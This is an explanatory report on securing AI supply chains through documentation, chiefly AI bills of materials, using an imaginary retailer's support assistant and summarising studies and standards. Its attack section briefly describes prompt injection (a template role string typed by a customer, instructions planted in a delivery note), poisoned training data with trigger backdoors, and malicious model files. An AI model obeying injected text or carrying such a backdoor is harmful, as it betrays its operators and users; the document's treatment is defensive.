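# How transparency and documentation help secure AI systems: attack detection, supply-chain visibility and AI bills of materials

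## AI supply chains, their attacks and the idea of a parts list

The supply chain of an AI system is the models, datasets, software, services and hardware used to build and run it, along with their suppliers. Few organisations make everything themselves. A typical developer downloads a model that someone else trained, adds open-source libraries and rents servers. A flaw or an attacker can enter through any of these suppliers, and the organisation at the end of the chain may not know all of them.

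In security, transparency means recording what an AI system's parts are, where they came from and how they were made, and giving that record to the people who defend the system. Supporters expect such records to help defenders find vulnerable components, notice tampering, trace poisoned data, investigate attacks and pass audits. These benefits depend on how people use the records, which don't stop attacks by themselves.

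### One assistant and its suppliers

An imaginary retailer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. Its engineers start with an open-weight language model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. A developer trained this base model on a large body of text and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The engineers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a public set of example dialogues and the retailer's own old support transcripts. For this they install open-source Python libraries, along with the other libraries those depend on. The finished model runs on rented cloud servers. A serving program places each customer's message inside a prompt template, the fixed text that gives the model its role, and fetches order details from a delivery company's online service.

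| Part | Who controls it | What the retailer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and its training data | The developer that trained it | Which version to download |
| Public dialogue set | Its maintainers and contributors | Which examples to keep |
| Support transcripts | The retailer, though customers wrote much of the text | Selection and storage |
| Libraries | Their maintainers and the package index that distributes them | Which versions to install |
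| Fine-tuned weights and prompt template | The retailer | Everything |
| Servers and order lookup | The cloud provider and the delivery company | Settings and access rights |
| Customer messages | Whoever types them | Filtering |

This split in control is common. In *TAIBOM*, a proposal for a cryptographically signed AI parts list, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) observe that different organisations often own the data, train the model and deploy it, which makes it hard to enforce security standards across the whole system. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance on parts lists for AI (2026) allows a model to have several producers, such as the companies involved in pre-training, post-training or fine-tuning. On that basis, the retailer is also a producer of its assistant's model.

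### Four kinds of attack

The most familiar danger from the libraries is a software dependency that is either vulnerable, meaning it contains an honest mistake that an attacker can exploit, or compromised, meaning an attacker has put code in it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, found both in developers' public discussions. The project llama-cpp-python relied on an old library that left it open to an injection attack. Attackers also exploited a flaw to publish malicious releases of Ultralytics, a model package that other projects build on, and these releases installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. At the retailer, a library like that would run with whatever access the training or serving machine has.

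An altered or malicious model file enters one step earlier, when the engineers download the base model, or later, if someone gains access to the storage where the retailer keeps its own weights. The attacker may have changed the weights so that the model behaves differently, or added code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, allows such code. Developers in the discussions that Nguyen and colleagues read called pickle "inherently insecure", and unsafe file loading came up 85 times in their sample.

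Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An attacker could poison the assistant through three sources: the text behind the base model, the public dialogue set and the support transcripts, which any past customer could have written in. The result may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Nguyen and colleagues found reports of milder problems. One user discovered malicious and phishing addresses in a dataset they were downloading. Another described a model that inserted unrequested web links after fine-tuning on a badly processed dataset. Neither report establishes that anyone added the material deliberately, which is often hard to determine because a dirty dataset and a sabotaged one can look alike.

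Adversarial inputs are the last attack on the path and occur while the service is running. The attacker leaves every file intact and sends the model an input that produces a wrong or forbidden output. In prompt injection, the best-known form for language models, the attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. Some prompt templates make this easy. Developers complained that the template for an Nvidia chat model marked the user's turn with an ordinary string of characters, so a customer could type the same string and get the model to treat the message as a system instruction.

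Some attacks on AI models can be addressed in other parts of the system. When developers reported that specially scaled images could deceive models running on TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, the proposed fix was to check inputs better in ordinary code, without changing any model.

### What developers report

The examples above come from a study, first released in December 2025, that also counts what developers of AI projects discuss. Nguyen and colleagues started with Hugging Face models that had at least one download and one "like", followed their links to code on GitHub, and collected about 2.2 million discussions and issue reports from the two sites. Only about 1 per cent contained an explicit security word such as "vulnerability", so the team labelled several hundred posts by hand and used them to train distilBERT, a small language model, to recognise security discussions that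 lack such words. On a separate test of 100 hand-labelled posts, the model's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

This produced 312,868 security discussions, about 14 per cent of everything collected. The researchers drew a random sample, removed 116 false alarms (13.3 per cent of the sample), and coded the remaining 753 posts by hand. They identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution, grouped under four themes. A post could receive more than one code.

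| Theme | Issues coded | Solutions coded |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Ordinary software problems are the most common, and together with problems in outside packages and services they make up 84 per cent of the issues. The share is this high partly because the definition of security is broad and includes accidents as well as attacks. The largest single group, with 325 codes, consists of mismatched files, frameworks and dependencies that crash a program or make it unstable. Without that group, software and outside packages and services would still account for four-fifths of the rest. The sampling doesn't explain the result either, since it should have favoured questions about models. Hugging Face supplied under 3 per cent of the security discussions but nearly half of the posts that the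 team coded.

The 77 data issues do not show that poisoning is rare, because developers discuss the problems they can see. A broken library produces an error message, but a model with a backdoor may work perfectly until someone uses the trigger. The study also covers only open-source projects. It does show that a parts list for AI has to cover the ordinary software properly, and that developers who find a fault in a model or dataset have few remedies to share.

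Only 320 of the discussions, about one in a thousand, had a link to a CVE identifier, the number a public catalogue uses to list a known vulnerability. Many of the others, such as those about crashes from incompatible files, would never qualify for one. The figure still matters because the best-established use of a parts list is to look up its entries in such a catalogue.

### From factory lists to software lists

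In manufacturing, a bill of materials lists the parts in a product, so that when a supplier recalls a part, the maker can tell which products contain it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) likewise lists a program's components and how they depend on one another, in a machine-readable format.

In *Multistakeholder Process on Promoting Software Component Transparency* (2018), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) traced the phrase "software bill of materials" to academic work from 1995. NTIA took up the idea because most modern software includes existing components, some of them vulnerable or out of date, and customers cannot see them: "it is hard to defend what one does not know". It brought software vendors and their customers together for a first meeting on 19 July 2018, hoping to encourage a more transparent market without necessarily regulating it. A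 second notice of the same title (NTIA, 2019) reported that the participants had divided the work into four strands: defining the problem, collecting uses, settling formats and running a trial in healthcare.

President Biden turned this voluntary effort into federal policy on 12 May 2021, when he signed Executive Order 14028, published in the Federal Register as *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021). In 2020 attackers had slipped a malicious update into software from the company SolarWinds, and more than 18,000 organisations installed it. The order does not name SolarWinds among its reasons, but the White House's fact sheet made the connection, as the law firm Akin Gump noted in *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain* (2021). The order likens an SBOM to the list of ingredients on food packaging. It called for guidance on giving purchasers an SBOM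 for each product, and it gave the Commerce Department and NTIA 60 days to publish the minimum contents. However, a list of components would not by itself have exposed the SolarWinds update, which came from the supplier customers expected.

NTIA published its minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the current version, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, with other US agencies and partners from thirteen countries. It applies to all software, including AI, but adds nothing specific to AI. For AI-specific guidance, CISA refers readers to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, whose voluntary guidance of May 2026 describes an "SBOM for AI", more often called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). An AIBOM lists models, datasets and how they were produced, as well as software.

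### Model cards and AI bills of materials

Many models already come with a model card, a document written mainly for people that describes the model's purpose, training, tests and limits. One of the retailer's engineers might read the base model's card to find out whether the model handles Spanish or what its makers warn against. An AIBOM would cover the whole assistant, including the fine-tuned model, the dialogue set, the libraries and the order-lookup service, and would give each part an identifier that a program can search for. It may also repeat a card's account of a model's capabilities and weaknesses.

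Model cards are hard to use as data. Hugging Face and GitHub have no standard way to connect a model to its code, so Nguyen and colleagues had to search model cards and accompanying files for web links. Of 687,653 active models, 179,045 had potential links, and these yielded 8,972 distinct connections between a Hugging Face project and a GitHub project.

Safronov and colleagues also object that producers write model cards about their own products, and that readers cannot use a card to check whether the data or model still matches its description. The objection is fair, but making an AIBOM machine-readable does not alone resolve it, because a producer can omit a dataset from a structured list as easily as from prose. Safronov and colleagues also consider the AI extensions of existing SBOM formats weak on verification, though they are proposing a rival to them.

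### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Three tools make some entries in a parts list checkable. The first is a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. If engineers compute the hash of the downloaded weights and it matches the value the developer published, they have the file the developer described. The match doesn't show whether that file was safe to begin with, and an attacker who can replace both the file and the published value will fool them.

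A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key or identity signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the signer was careful or honest. NTIA's 2021 minimum requirements for an SBOM did not include component hashes or a signature on the SBOM, but CISA added both in 2026.

Provenance is the record of where a component came from and what people did to it. For a model, this includes its lineage, the chain of earlier models and datasets it was derived from. Defenders can use lineage to work out where to look for news. Nguyen and colleagues found 80 discussions on the Hugging Face page of Google's base model gemma-2b and three on that of one fine-tuned variant. Not all of the 80 concern security, but a company that used the variant without knowing its base model would miss any that did.

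### From record to action

NTIA put a warning into its first notice: "Transparency itself is not sufficient; the data must be useful and actionable." Spelled out, every claim that documentation makes an AI system more secure depends on a chain of five links:

1. Somebody records a fact about a component.
2. The record is true.
3. Somebody compares it with something else, such as a catalogue of known flaws or a freshly computed hash.
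4. Somebody notices the match or the mismatch.
5. Somebody acts.

Depending on the attack, either a match or a mismatch can indicate a problem. A library needs attention if it matches an entry in the catalogue of flaws, and a model file needs attention if it does not match its published hash. The following sections test each of these links.

Suppose a serious flaw is disclosed in a small library deep inside the retailer's serving program, as happened in 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. If the retailer's SBOM covers only the libraries its engineers chose directly, it will not list this one. If an engineer changed the library's version by hand last month without updating the SBOM, it will list the wrong version. A valid signature will not reveal that error, because it shows only that the SBOM arrived unaltered, which CISA distinguishes from confirming that it is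 accurate and complete. Even a correct SBOM helps only if it is checked against new disclosures. If the check is automatic, staff may ignore its alert because they have learned to ignore hundreds of others, or the person who sees it may lack the authority to take the assistant offline.

People can also supply the later links without a formal parts list. In the Ultralytics case, developers noticed and reported a discrepancy in the package on PyPI, the index from which Python programmers install libraries. Other projects that used the package also raised alarms after detecting the cryptocurrency mining, and the main discussion grew to more than 150 interactions as developers worked out the damage and shared fixes. Nguyen and colleagues mention no bill of materials in their account.

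Checking an AI system's components does not detect adversarial inputs. When a customer types a prompt injection into a retailer's assistant, the weights still match their hash, the libraries still match the software bill of materials (SBOM) and every signature is still valid. To catch the attack, a defender needs to check something else, such as a record of what the customer typed and what the assistant did next.

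## What an AI bill of materials records

There is no agreed list of what an AIBOM must contain. The closest to an official list is the voluntary guidance that the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026. It lists 50 "elements", which are pieces of information such as a model's version, and groups them into seven "clusters". The group's earlier paper, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the idea in June 2025 with a rough set of clusters and little detail. From August 2025 to February 2026, the group's specialists, led by Italy and Germany, adjusted some clusters, added some and dropped others.

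The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts the guidance with parallel EU AI Act duties that will be binding once they take effect.

### The seven clusters

| Cluster and number of elements | Most useful for security | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Author, signature, timestamp, generation context, dependency relationship | Judge who made the list and how old it is; trace a flaw from one part to everything that includes it |
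| System-level properties (9) | Components, data flow, data usage | Find the outside services that receive customers' data or send text to the model |
| Models (13) | Identifier, version, hash, producer, description | Look the model up, check its file, and find out which earlier model it came from |
| Datasets (10) | Identifier, hash, provenance, sensitivity, dependency relationship | Find models trained on a poisoned dataset; judge what a leak would expose |
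| Infrastructure (2) | Software, link to a hardware list | Compare firmware, frameworks and libraries with known flaws |
| Security properties (4) | Controls, vulnerability referencing, policy information | Learn which defences exist and where to look up or report a flaw |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security metrics, operational indicators | Compare results of tests for manipulation; notice when response times depart from the norm |

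The metadata cluster describes the AIBOM itself. One of its entries, the generation context, records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. If the retailer's engineers list their libraries before the build and the build then pulls in another one, the list will be incomplete even though it was accurate when they wrote it. A defender who sees that the list predates the build knows to scan the finished program as well.

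Data flow is the element most relevant to the attacks that file checks miss. For the retailer's assistant, it would show that text from the delivery company's order lookup reaches the model. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction in a delivery note, and a team that filters only what customers type would miss it.

Some elements are easier to search than others. The G7 group puts a model's lineage in the "model description", alongside its capabilities and limitations, where it may be written as a sentence that software can't interpret. The dependency relationship in the metadata cluster can also record that one component derives largely from another, and it is the better place for lineage because software can search it. For other elements, including how a model was trained and how a system uses data, the group's example is a web link to documentation. A link is useful to someone who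 has time to read, but not to a company that wants to search hundreds of systems quickly.

The group also considered an element for autonomy, the extent to which a system makes decisions by itself. Members agreed that this could help a defender estimate the damage from a compromise. For example, a compromised assistant that only reports delivery dates can mislead customers, while one that issues refunds can also lose money before anyone checks. But the group left the element out, noting that jurisdictions may address autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. Readers of an AIBOM therefore have to infer autonomy from the listed components and data flows.

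### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list specifies what information to record but not which file format to use. CycloneDX and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), the two formats CISA identifies as widely used for SBOMs, both now cover AI.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, develops the bill of materials format CycloneDX. Version 1.5, released in June 2023, added support for AI models and datasets. An AIBOM in this format is called an ML-BOM, for machine learning. The standards body Ecma International adopted version 1.7 in its *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). OWASP has announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

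The Linux Foundation's SPDX format added AI and Dataset profiles, which are sets of fields for describing models and datasets, in version 3.0 in April 2024. The international standard for SPDX dates from 2021, so it lacks them. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2025), raised the minimum versions in its SBOM guideline to SPDX 3.0.1 and CycloneDX 1.6, so a file that meets the minimum in either format can also describe AI components.

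| What the author records | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component of the type "machine-learning-model", with a model card inside its entry | A package described with the AI profile |
| A dataset | A short description inside the model card, or a separate "data" component | A package described with the Dataset profile |
| The base model | An "ancestor" in the model's pedigree | A relationship between two packages |
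| A dependency | A separate list of which component depends on which | A relationship of a named type, such as "depends on" |

CycloneDX and SPDX differ mainly in where they record links. CycloneDX puts much of the information about a model in the model's own entry, including the models it was derived from and pointers to its datasets, which makes each entry easier to read on its own. SPDX records each link as a separate statement, for example that model A was trained on dataset B. This makes it easier to find which models used dataset B, though a program can also find them in a CycloneDX file if the dataset has its own entry.

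OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, allows a short in-line description for data that is private, filtered or scattered across storage. For most security purposes, the guide recommends a full component instead, because only a full component has room for provenance, ancestry and attestations (signed statements about how someone made or tested the data). The short form is enough for a hospital to disclose that it used private patient records, but it is little help to an investigator looking for poisoned records.

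The guide identifies a model by its package URL, a standard string that gives the site, owner, name and exact version. Many models have no ordinary version number, so the guide uses the commit hash, a code that identifies one saved state of a repository's files. The guide also lists the manufacturer and the supplier separately. In its example, Qwen-7B's manufacturer is Alibaba Cloud and its supplier is Hugging Face. Defenders need both names because a break-in at the developer puts a different set of models at risk than a break-in at the download site.

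A file can pass a format check even if its contents are wrong. Two sample entries in the guide contain errors of this kind, with each value in the right field and in the right form. One gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't contain the score. The other gives two different datasets the same name. Their identifiers differ, so a search should use identifiers rather than names, which are for human readers.

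### How volunteers wrote the SPDX profiles

The SPDX community formed its AI working group in 2021. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's work as action research, in which researchers take part in the project they study and revise it in repeated cycles. Anyone could join the weekly one-hour meetings. Participants proposed fields in early 2022, and from July they compared these with model cards and two similar kinds of documentation, datasheets and factsheets.

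The group considered 103 candidate fields and kept a field only if it served the purpose of an AIBOM, could be recorded in a workable way, and had consensus support. The AI profile has 20 fields and the Dataset profile has 18, although the paper gives the total as 36. Only five of the AI fields and six of the Dataset fields are required. The group chose the required fields because they were the most likely to exist already in real projects and to satisfy regulators or auditors. It postponed more ambitious fields to later releases.

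Public consultation began on 8 May 2023 and brought 20 proposed changes specific to AI, of which the group accepted 16. By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, but only 20 of them had come to more than six meetings, so a much smaller circle did the steady work. The team then checked the result against regulations and six industry uses, interviewed ten practitioners and ran a case study at a multinational company. That is more testing than most such lists receive, although the people who wrote the fields also did the testing. Rajbahadur and colleagues call CycloneDX a credible alternative to SPDX, which they don't present as the definitive format.

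### A parts list for the retailer's assistant

The table below is a shortened AIBOM for the imaginary retailer's assistant, with invented names and values. Its metadata would state that the retailer's engineers made it in CycloneDX 1.7 on 2 November 2026, after the build, and signed it.

| Entry | Version | Identifier | Hash (shortened) | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order-assistant | 3.2 | shop:system:assistant | See parts | None |
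| support-model (fine-tuned) | 2026-10-14 | shop:model:support | 9c41…e07b | None |
| base-7b (base model) | 3f9c2e1 | pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b | 51d8…a3f2 | Training method only partly described |
| base-text (its training data) | Unknown | None | Unknown | Developer withholds sources |
| shop-dialogues (public dataset) | 8a07d44 | pkg:huggingface/example-group/shop-dialogues | e6b0…174c | Many contributors unknown |
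| transcripts (retailer's dataset) | 2026-09-30 | shop:data:transcripts | 07fa…d92e | Contents withheld: personal data |
| tune-kit (training library) | 1.6.0 | pkg:pypi/tune-kit | b35c…886d | None |
| serve-kit (serving program) | 2.4.1 | pkg:pypi/serve-kit | 42e9…0c1a | None |
| web-kit (library) | 5.0.2 | pkg:pypi/web-kit | d17f…5b60 | None |
| parse-kit (library) | 1.0.8 | pkg:pypi/parse-kit | 6a8d…f349 | None |
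| prompt-template | 12 | shop:prompt:assistant | c820…7e15 | None |
| order-lookup (delivery company) | API 2 | shop:service:order-lookup | None possible | Software behind the service unknown |

The last column follows a rule that CISA tightened in 2026. The author of an SBOM should now state whether they don't know a missing fact or are withholding it. The retailer can ask the base model's developer for withheld facts, such as the sources of its training text, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, but it can't get a contributor's name from anyone if nobody recorded it.

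In CycloneDX, the entry for the fine-tuned model would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "bom-ref": "support-model",
  "name": "support-model",
  "version": "2026-10-14",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9c41…e07b" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "base-7b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@3f9c2e1"
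    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{ "ref": "shop-dialogues" }, { "ref": "transcripts" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The references turn the flat table into a dependency graph, a map of which parts rest on which others:

```
order-assistant
├── includes support-model
│   ├── derived from base-7b
│   │   └── trained on base-text (sources withheld)
│   ├── trained on shop-dialogues
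│   ├── trained on transcripts
│   └── trained with tune-kit
│       └── depends on parse-kit
├── includes serve-kit
│   └── depends on web-kit
│       └── depends on parse-kit
├── includes prompt-template
└── calls order-lookup (contents unknown)
```

An investigator usually starts at the bottom of such a graph and works upward. Suppose someone reports a serious flaw in parse-kit 1.0.8, a library the engineers never chose and may not have heard of. The library appears in two places, and the retailer has to fix both. One path leads through web-kit and serve-kit to the live assistant, which strangers can reach over the internet. The other leads through tune-kit to the machine where the engineers trained the model and where the support transcripts are stored.

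If someone reports a problem with the shop-dialogues dataset, the bill of materials shows that support-model was trained on it. Updating the dataset won't repair the model, so the engineers would have to test the model and perhaps train it again.

If attackers are reported to have planted text on certain websites, the retailer can't start tracing the path, because the developer withholds the sources of base-text. CISA wants an SBOM to be complete enough that a reader can conclude an unlisted component is absent. The retailer can draw that conclusion about its libraries but not about the base model's training text.

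Real entries are longer. The weights of Qwen-7B alone fill eight files, and the CycloneDX guide gives each file its own entry under the model's entry. An author can then declare the file list complete, so any extra file in the repository needs an explanation.

### Parts that are hard to list

The retailer's example is an easier case because the company holds its own weights. Many companies instead rent a model through an API, which lets their software send text to the provider and get an answer back. If the retailer did this, it would have no model file to hash. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to mark the hash as unknown in this situation. The record would then identify the model only by its provider, product name and perhaps version. The retailer could still use the record to find every system that calls the model when the provider reports an incident, but it couldn't check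 for itself which model is answering.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. Information on where the data came from will therefore often be missing for the models that most people use, and asking the provider may not help much.

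A rented model may also change while its name stays the same. The retailer's AIBOM would then be wrong even though the retailer had changed nothing. CISA calls for a new SBOM with every version of a program, but acknowledges that cloud services change so often that new lists could overwhelm both sender and receiver. One remedy it mentions is an interface from which customers can fetch a snapshot of the current list. This would work for rented models if providers recorded each model change there.

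Companies that train their own models face a milder version of the problem. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software-security group SAFECode, argues that they can't produce an AIBOM just once, because datasets, weights, code and settings change over a model's life. A team that generates its AIBOM only when it releases software would miss a model retrained overnight on new transcripts.

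Text gathered from the web is hard to list because it can be very large and its boundaries can be hard to define. The G7 group gives the example of a hash "over the dataset file", which suits a single file like shop-dialogues. Friedman and Leiserson note that very large datasets, or collections of documents in a shared store, may need some other cryptographic identifier, and that a dataset that keeps changing may need a dated release instead of a version number. A developer can hash every file and then hash the list of those hashes. The final hash identifies the snapshot the developer used, but an investigator can find one poisoned page in that snapshot only if the developer kept the list.

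Other facts about web data also have no single answer. For example, a dataset with pages from dozens of countries has no one country of origin. Friedman and Leiserson also observe that the field has no agreed way to describe cleaning and filtering, and that someone who receives data that another party has processed may not know what that party removed.

Agents, AI systems that choose and carry out actions through other software, add parts that exist only briefly. A program can create an agent for one task, give it a user's permissions, let it call several outside tools and then delete it. A developer may connect the agent to those tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for doing so. Friedman and Leiserson conclude that an AIBOM can describe what a system consists of but can't fully capture its state or behaviour at a given moment.

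Some parts of an agent are stable enough to list. The CycloneDX guide covers prompt templates. The G7 list has no element specifically for prompts, but its data-flow element covers outside services and the protocols that agents use among themselves. If the retailer connected its assistant to a refund tool, the AIBOM could list the tool, its operator and the version of the connector. The retailer would need logs to see which refunds the assistant had issued.

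CycloneDX 2.0 would go further. According to OWASP CycloneDX, it will have separate places for an agent's declared behaviour, including the tools it may call and the points where a person must approve an action, and its observed behaviour. A defender could compare the two. OWASP envisages that an agent could produce the record of its observed behaviour itself, but a compromised agent's record could be unreliable. It would then be essential to have a test suite or an independent assessor verify the record, as OWASP suggests.

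### A short list or a long one

Friedman and Leiserson want to start with a smaller, "foundational" list of nine fields for a model and nine for a dataset, in addition to a full SBOM for the software. Both lists include the name, version, location or identifier, an integrity check such as a hash, licence, supplier, original creator and supporting documents. The ninth field is lineage for a model and sensitivity for a dataset.

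The G7 list has 23 elements for models and datasets, so the two proposals differ by only five fields on the core AI components. They differ more on the other clusters. The G7 list has 17 elements for the system as a whole, its infrastructure, its security properties and its performance. An ordinary SBOM would cover some of these, such as the libraries. Friedman and Leiserson single out "security controls" and "model input-output properties" as open-ended, and say that some elements need a lot of work on their definitions before companies could fill them in consistently. One supplier might write only "access controls" while another attaches forty pages, and no program could compare the two answers.

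They also object, less convincingly, that a list its own publishers call "not mandatory" can hardly serve as a minimum standard. CISA's general list creates no new requirements either, and companies can still write it into their contracts. The main problem is that the G7 group sets no priorities. It describes all the clusters apart from metadata as equally important, so a small supplier with time for ten fields can't tell whether to begin with the model's hash or the system's uptime. The SPDX working group did set priorities, making 11 fields required and many others optional.

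The main argument for keeping an AI bill of materials short is that it helps adoption. Friedman, who ran NTIA's work on SBOMs, and Leiserson credit the success of SBOMs to an open process in which software companies, security researchers and open-source developers agreed on a modest set of minimum requirements. Toolmakers then knew what to build and customers knew what to request. Friedman and Leiserson expect that without such agreement, some companies will invest too little in transparency and others will spend money collecting data that does little to reduce risk.

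The best argument for a longer list also comes from the history of SBOMs. The official minimum did not include component hashes until 2026, so for five years a supplier could meet it with an SBOM that gave customers no way to check any file. If a short AIBOM list leaves out something defenders need, they may wait just as long for it to be added.

The foundational list may already have such a gap. Friedman and Leiserson place a dataset's origin, lineage and processing history in a second group that needs further work before anyone can standardise it, yet investigators need those facts to trace poisoned data. Somewhat inconsistently, the memo later argues that secrecy is no reason to drop these fields from a minimum, and that whoever compiles the bill of materials should record missing information as a "known unknown". The later position is better. A supplier can write "withheld" in a few seconds,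 and a buyer who sees that entry can compare it with a competitor's or ask about it before signing a contract, but may never think to ask if the field doesn't exist.

A workable compromise would require a few fields that programs can check, such as identifiers, versions, hashes and lineage, and include a larger set that suppliers could answer with "unknown" or "withheld". It would still depend on suppliers answering honestly and on customers caring whether they do.

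Friedman and Leiserson also suggest a rule that policymakers could introduce before anyone agrees on how long the list should be. Producers would have to know what is in their products and answer questions about it, but they wouldn't have to hand over a file in a set format. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its third-party components, and a similar rule for AI could add models and datasets. The retailer could then ask its delivery company whether the order-lookup service uses a particular model. During an attack, though, searching a list of its own would be quicker than waiting for a reply.

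## How the records are made and how complete they are

A supplier can write an AIBOM by hand, use a program to extract it from what a model's publisher has already posted, or have the training software record facts while it runs. Most of the evidence on completeness comes from extraction, because researchers can run a program on thousands of public models without asking anyone for help. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) extracted AIBOMs for 97,940 models in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*.

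### By hand, by extraction or during training

People who write an AIBOM by hand can include information that no program could find, such as why they removed certain examples from a dataset, but they also forget things and leave optional fields blank. On Hugging Face, publishers enter much of a model's metadata themselves. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models there and found that more than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method (how the model was derived from its parent, such as by fine-tuning) were empty. Handwritten entries also go out of date when people copy them from one version to the next.

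Extraction takes much less work. OWASP offers a free generator that takes the name of a Hugging Face model, reads its card and configuration files, and produces an AIBOM in CycloneDX format. Anything missing from the model's page will also be missing from the AIBOM, and the program makes further mistakes when it has to interpret prose. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports on 2,055 test cases in which the cards lacked the structured header that may state the base model, so a program had to find it in the text. The first model that the card mentioned was the right one only 54 per cent of the time.

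A program can also predict information that a publisher left out. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers on the names of the settings in each model's configuration file and the tags on its page. The classifiers predicted the model's type correctly 97.7 per cent of the time and its task 91.3 per cent of the time. When the team filled in missing reuse methods this way, the number of derivation chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788. But the method labels every model, however unusual, and a reader can't tell a prediction from a publisher's declaration unless the AIBOM marks it. Errors also accumulate along a chain. If each label had an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, all the labels in a chain of five would be right only 59 per cent of the time.

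Recording during training avoids relying on people's memory or guesswork, since the training program has to open the dataset files and load the libraries anyway. Erfan and colleagues' *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a tool that records the datasets, software environment and file hashes during training, then signs the result. The tool can't record what happened elsewhere. At the retailer, it would record the exact hash of the public dialogue set, but not that a contributor had copied half the dialogues from a forum. If an engineer cleaned the support transcripts on a laptop before uploading them, it would record only the cleaned version. It also can't record how the base model was trained, because another company has already trained it.

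### What 97,940 generated records contain

Erfan and colleagues started with 2,942,466 public model records and kept the 3.3 per cent with more than 100 downloads, partly to limit the computing needed and partly to focus on models that people use. About 84 per cent of these models generate text. The team ran OWASP's generator on each one and used the completeness score that the generator calculates, which has a maximum of 100:

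```
category points = (fields present ÷ fields in category) × category weight
final score     = sum of category points × penalty factor
```

The penalty factor is 1 if no penalty applies. A record loses 10 per cent if two or three "critical" fields are missing and 20 per cent if four or more are. It loses 5 per cent if five or more "important" fields are missing. Both penalties can apply to the same record.

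| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Average points | Points at the lowest coverage found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 | 1.8 |
| External links | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 | 5.0 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.00 | 49.1 |

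The actual average was 54.31, or 4.7 per cent below 57, which suggests that most records received the 5 per cent penalty.

A publisher can earn most of these points with little work, as the last column shows. A record with the lowest coverage in every category gets 49.1 points, which the 5 per cent penalty reduces to 46.6, the lowest score in the study. The 20 points for required fields come from the format's name and version, a serial number and the version of the AIBOM itself, all of which the generator can supply. Another five come from links to the model's web page and download location, which follow from its address on Hugging Face. The best score was 68.7, so only 22 points separate an almost empty model card from the fullest one. A company that required a score of 50 would accept at least three-quarters of the models.

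OWASP presents the score as a way to evaluate both quality and coverage, but it measures coverage much better than quality. Nearly every record has a description, for example, yet in all but 211 of them it is only placeholder text. The individual fields are more informative than the total:

| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and package URL | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
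| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use, information about training, test metrics | 0% |

A defender who knows the name of a compromised model could use these records to find which systems contain it. The records would be much less useful for tracing poisoned data, since three in five don't name any dataset. Erfan and colleagues give no figures for file hashes or base models, so a high score doesn't show that a defender could check the model's files or trace its lineage.

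### Missing from the page or missed by the program

Seven model-card fields, including intended use, were missing from all 97,940 records. Yet D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *ALOHA*, had counted the headings in the 10,000 most downloaded model cards and found "intended uses & limitations" in 587 and "intended use" in 343. Unless almost all of those publishers later deleted the sections, OWASP's generator failed to extract them.

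Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may have influenced which fields appear. They checked 100 records by hand to confirm that they had copied the generator's scores correctly, but did not compare the records with the original cards. Their advice that publishers document more is sensible, but the zeros are weak evidence for it.

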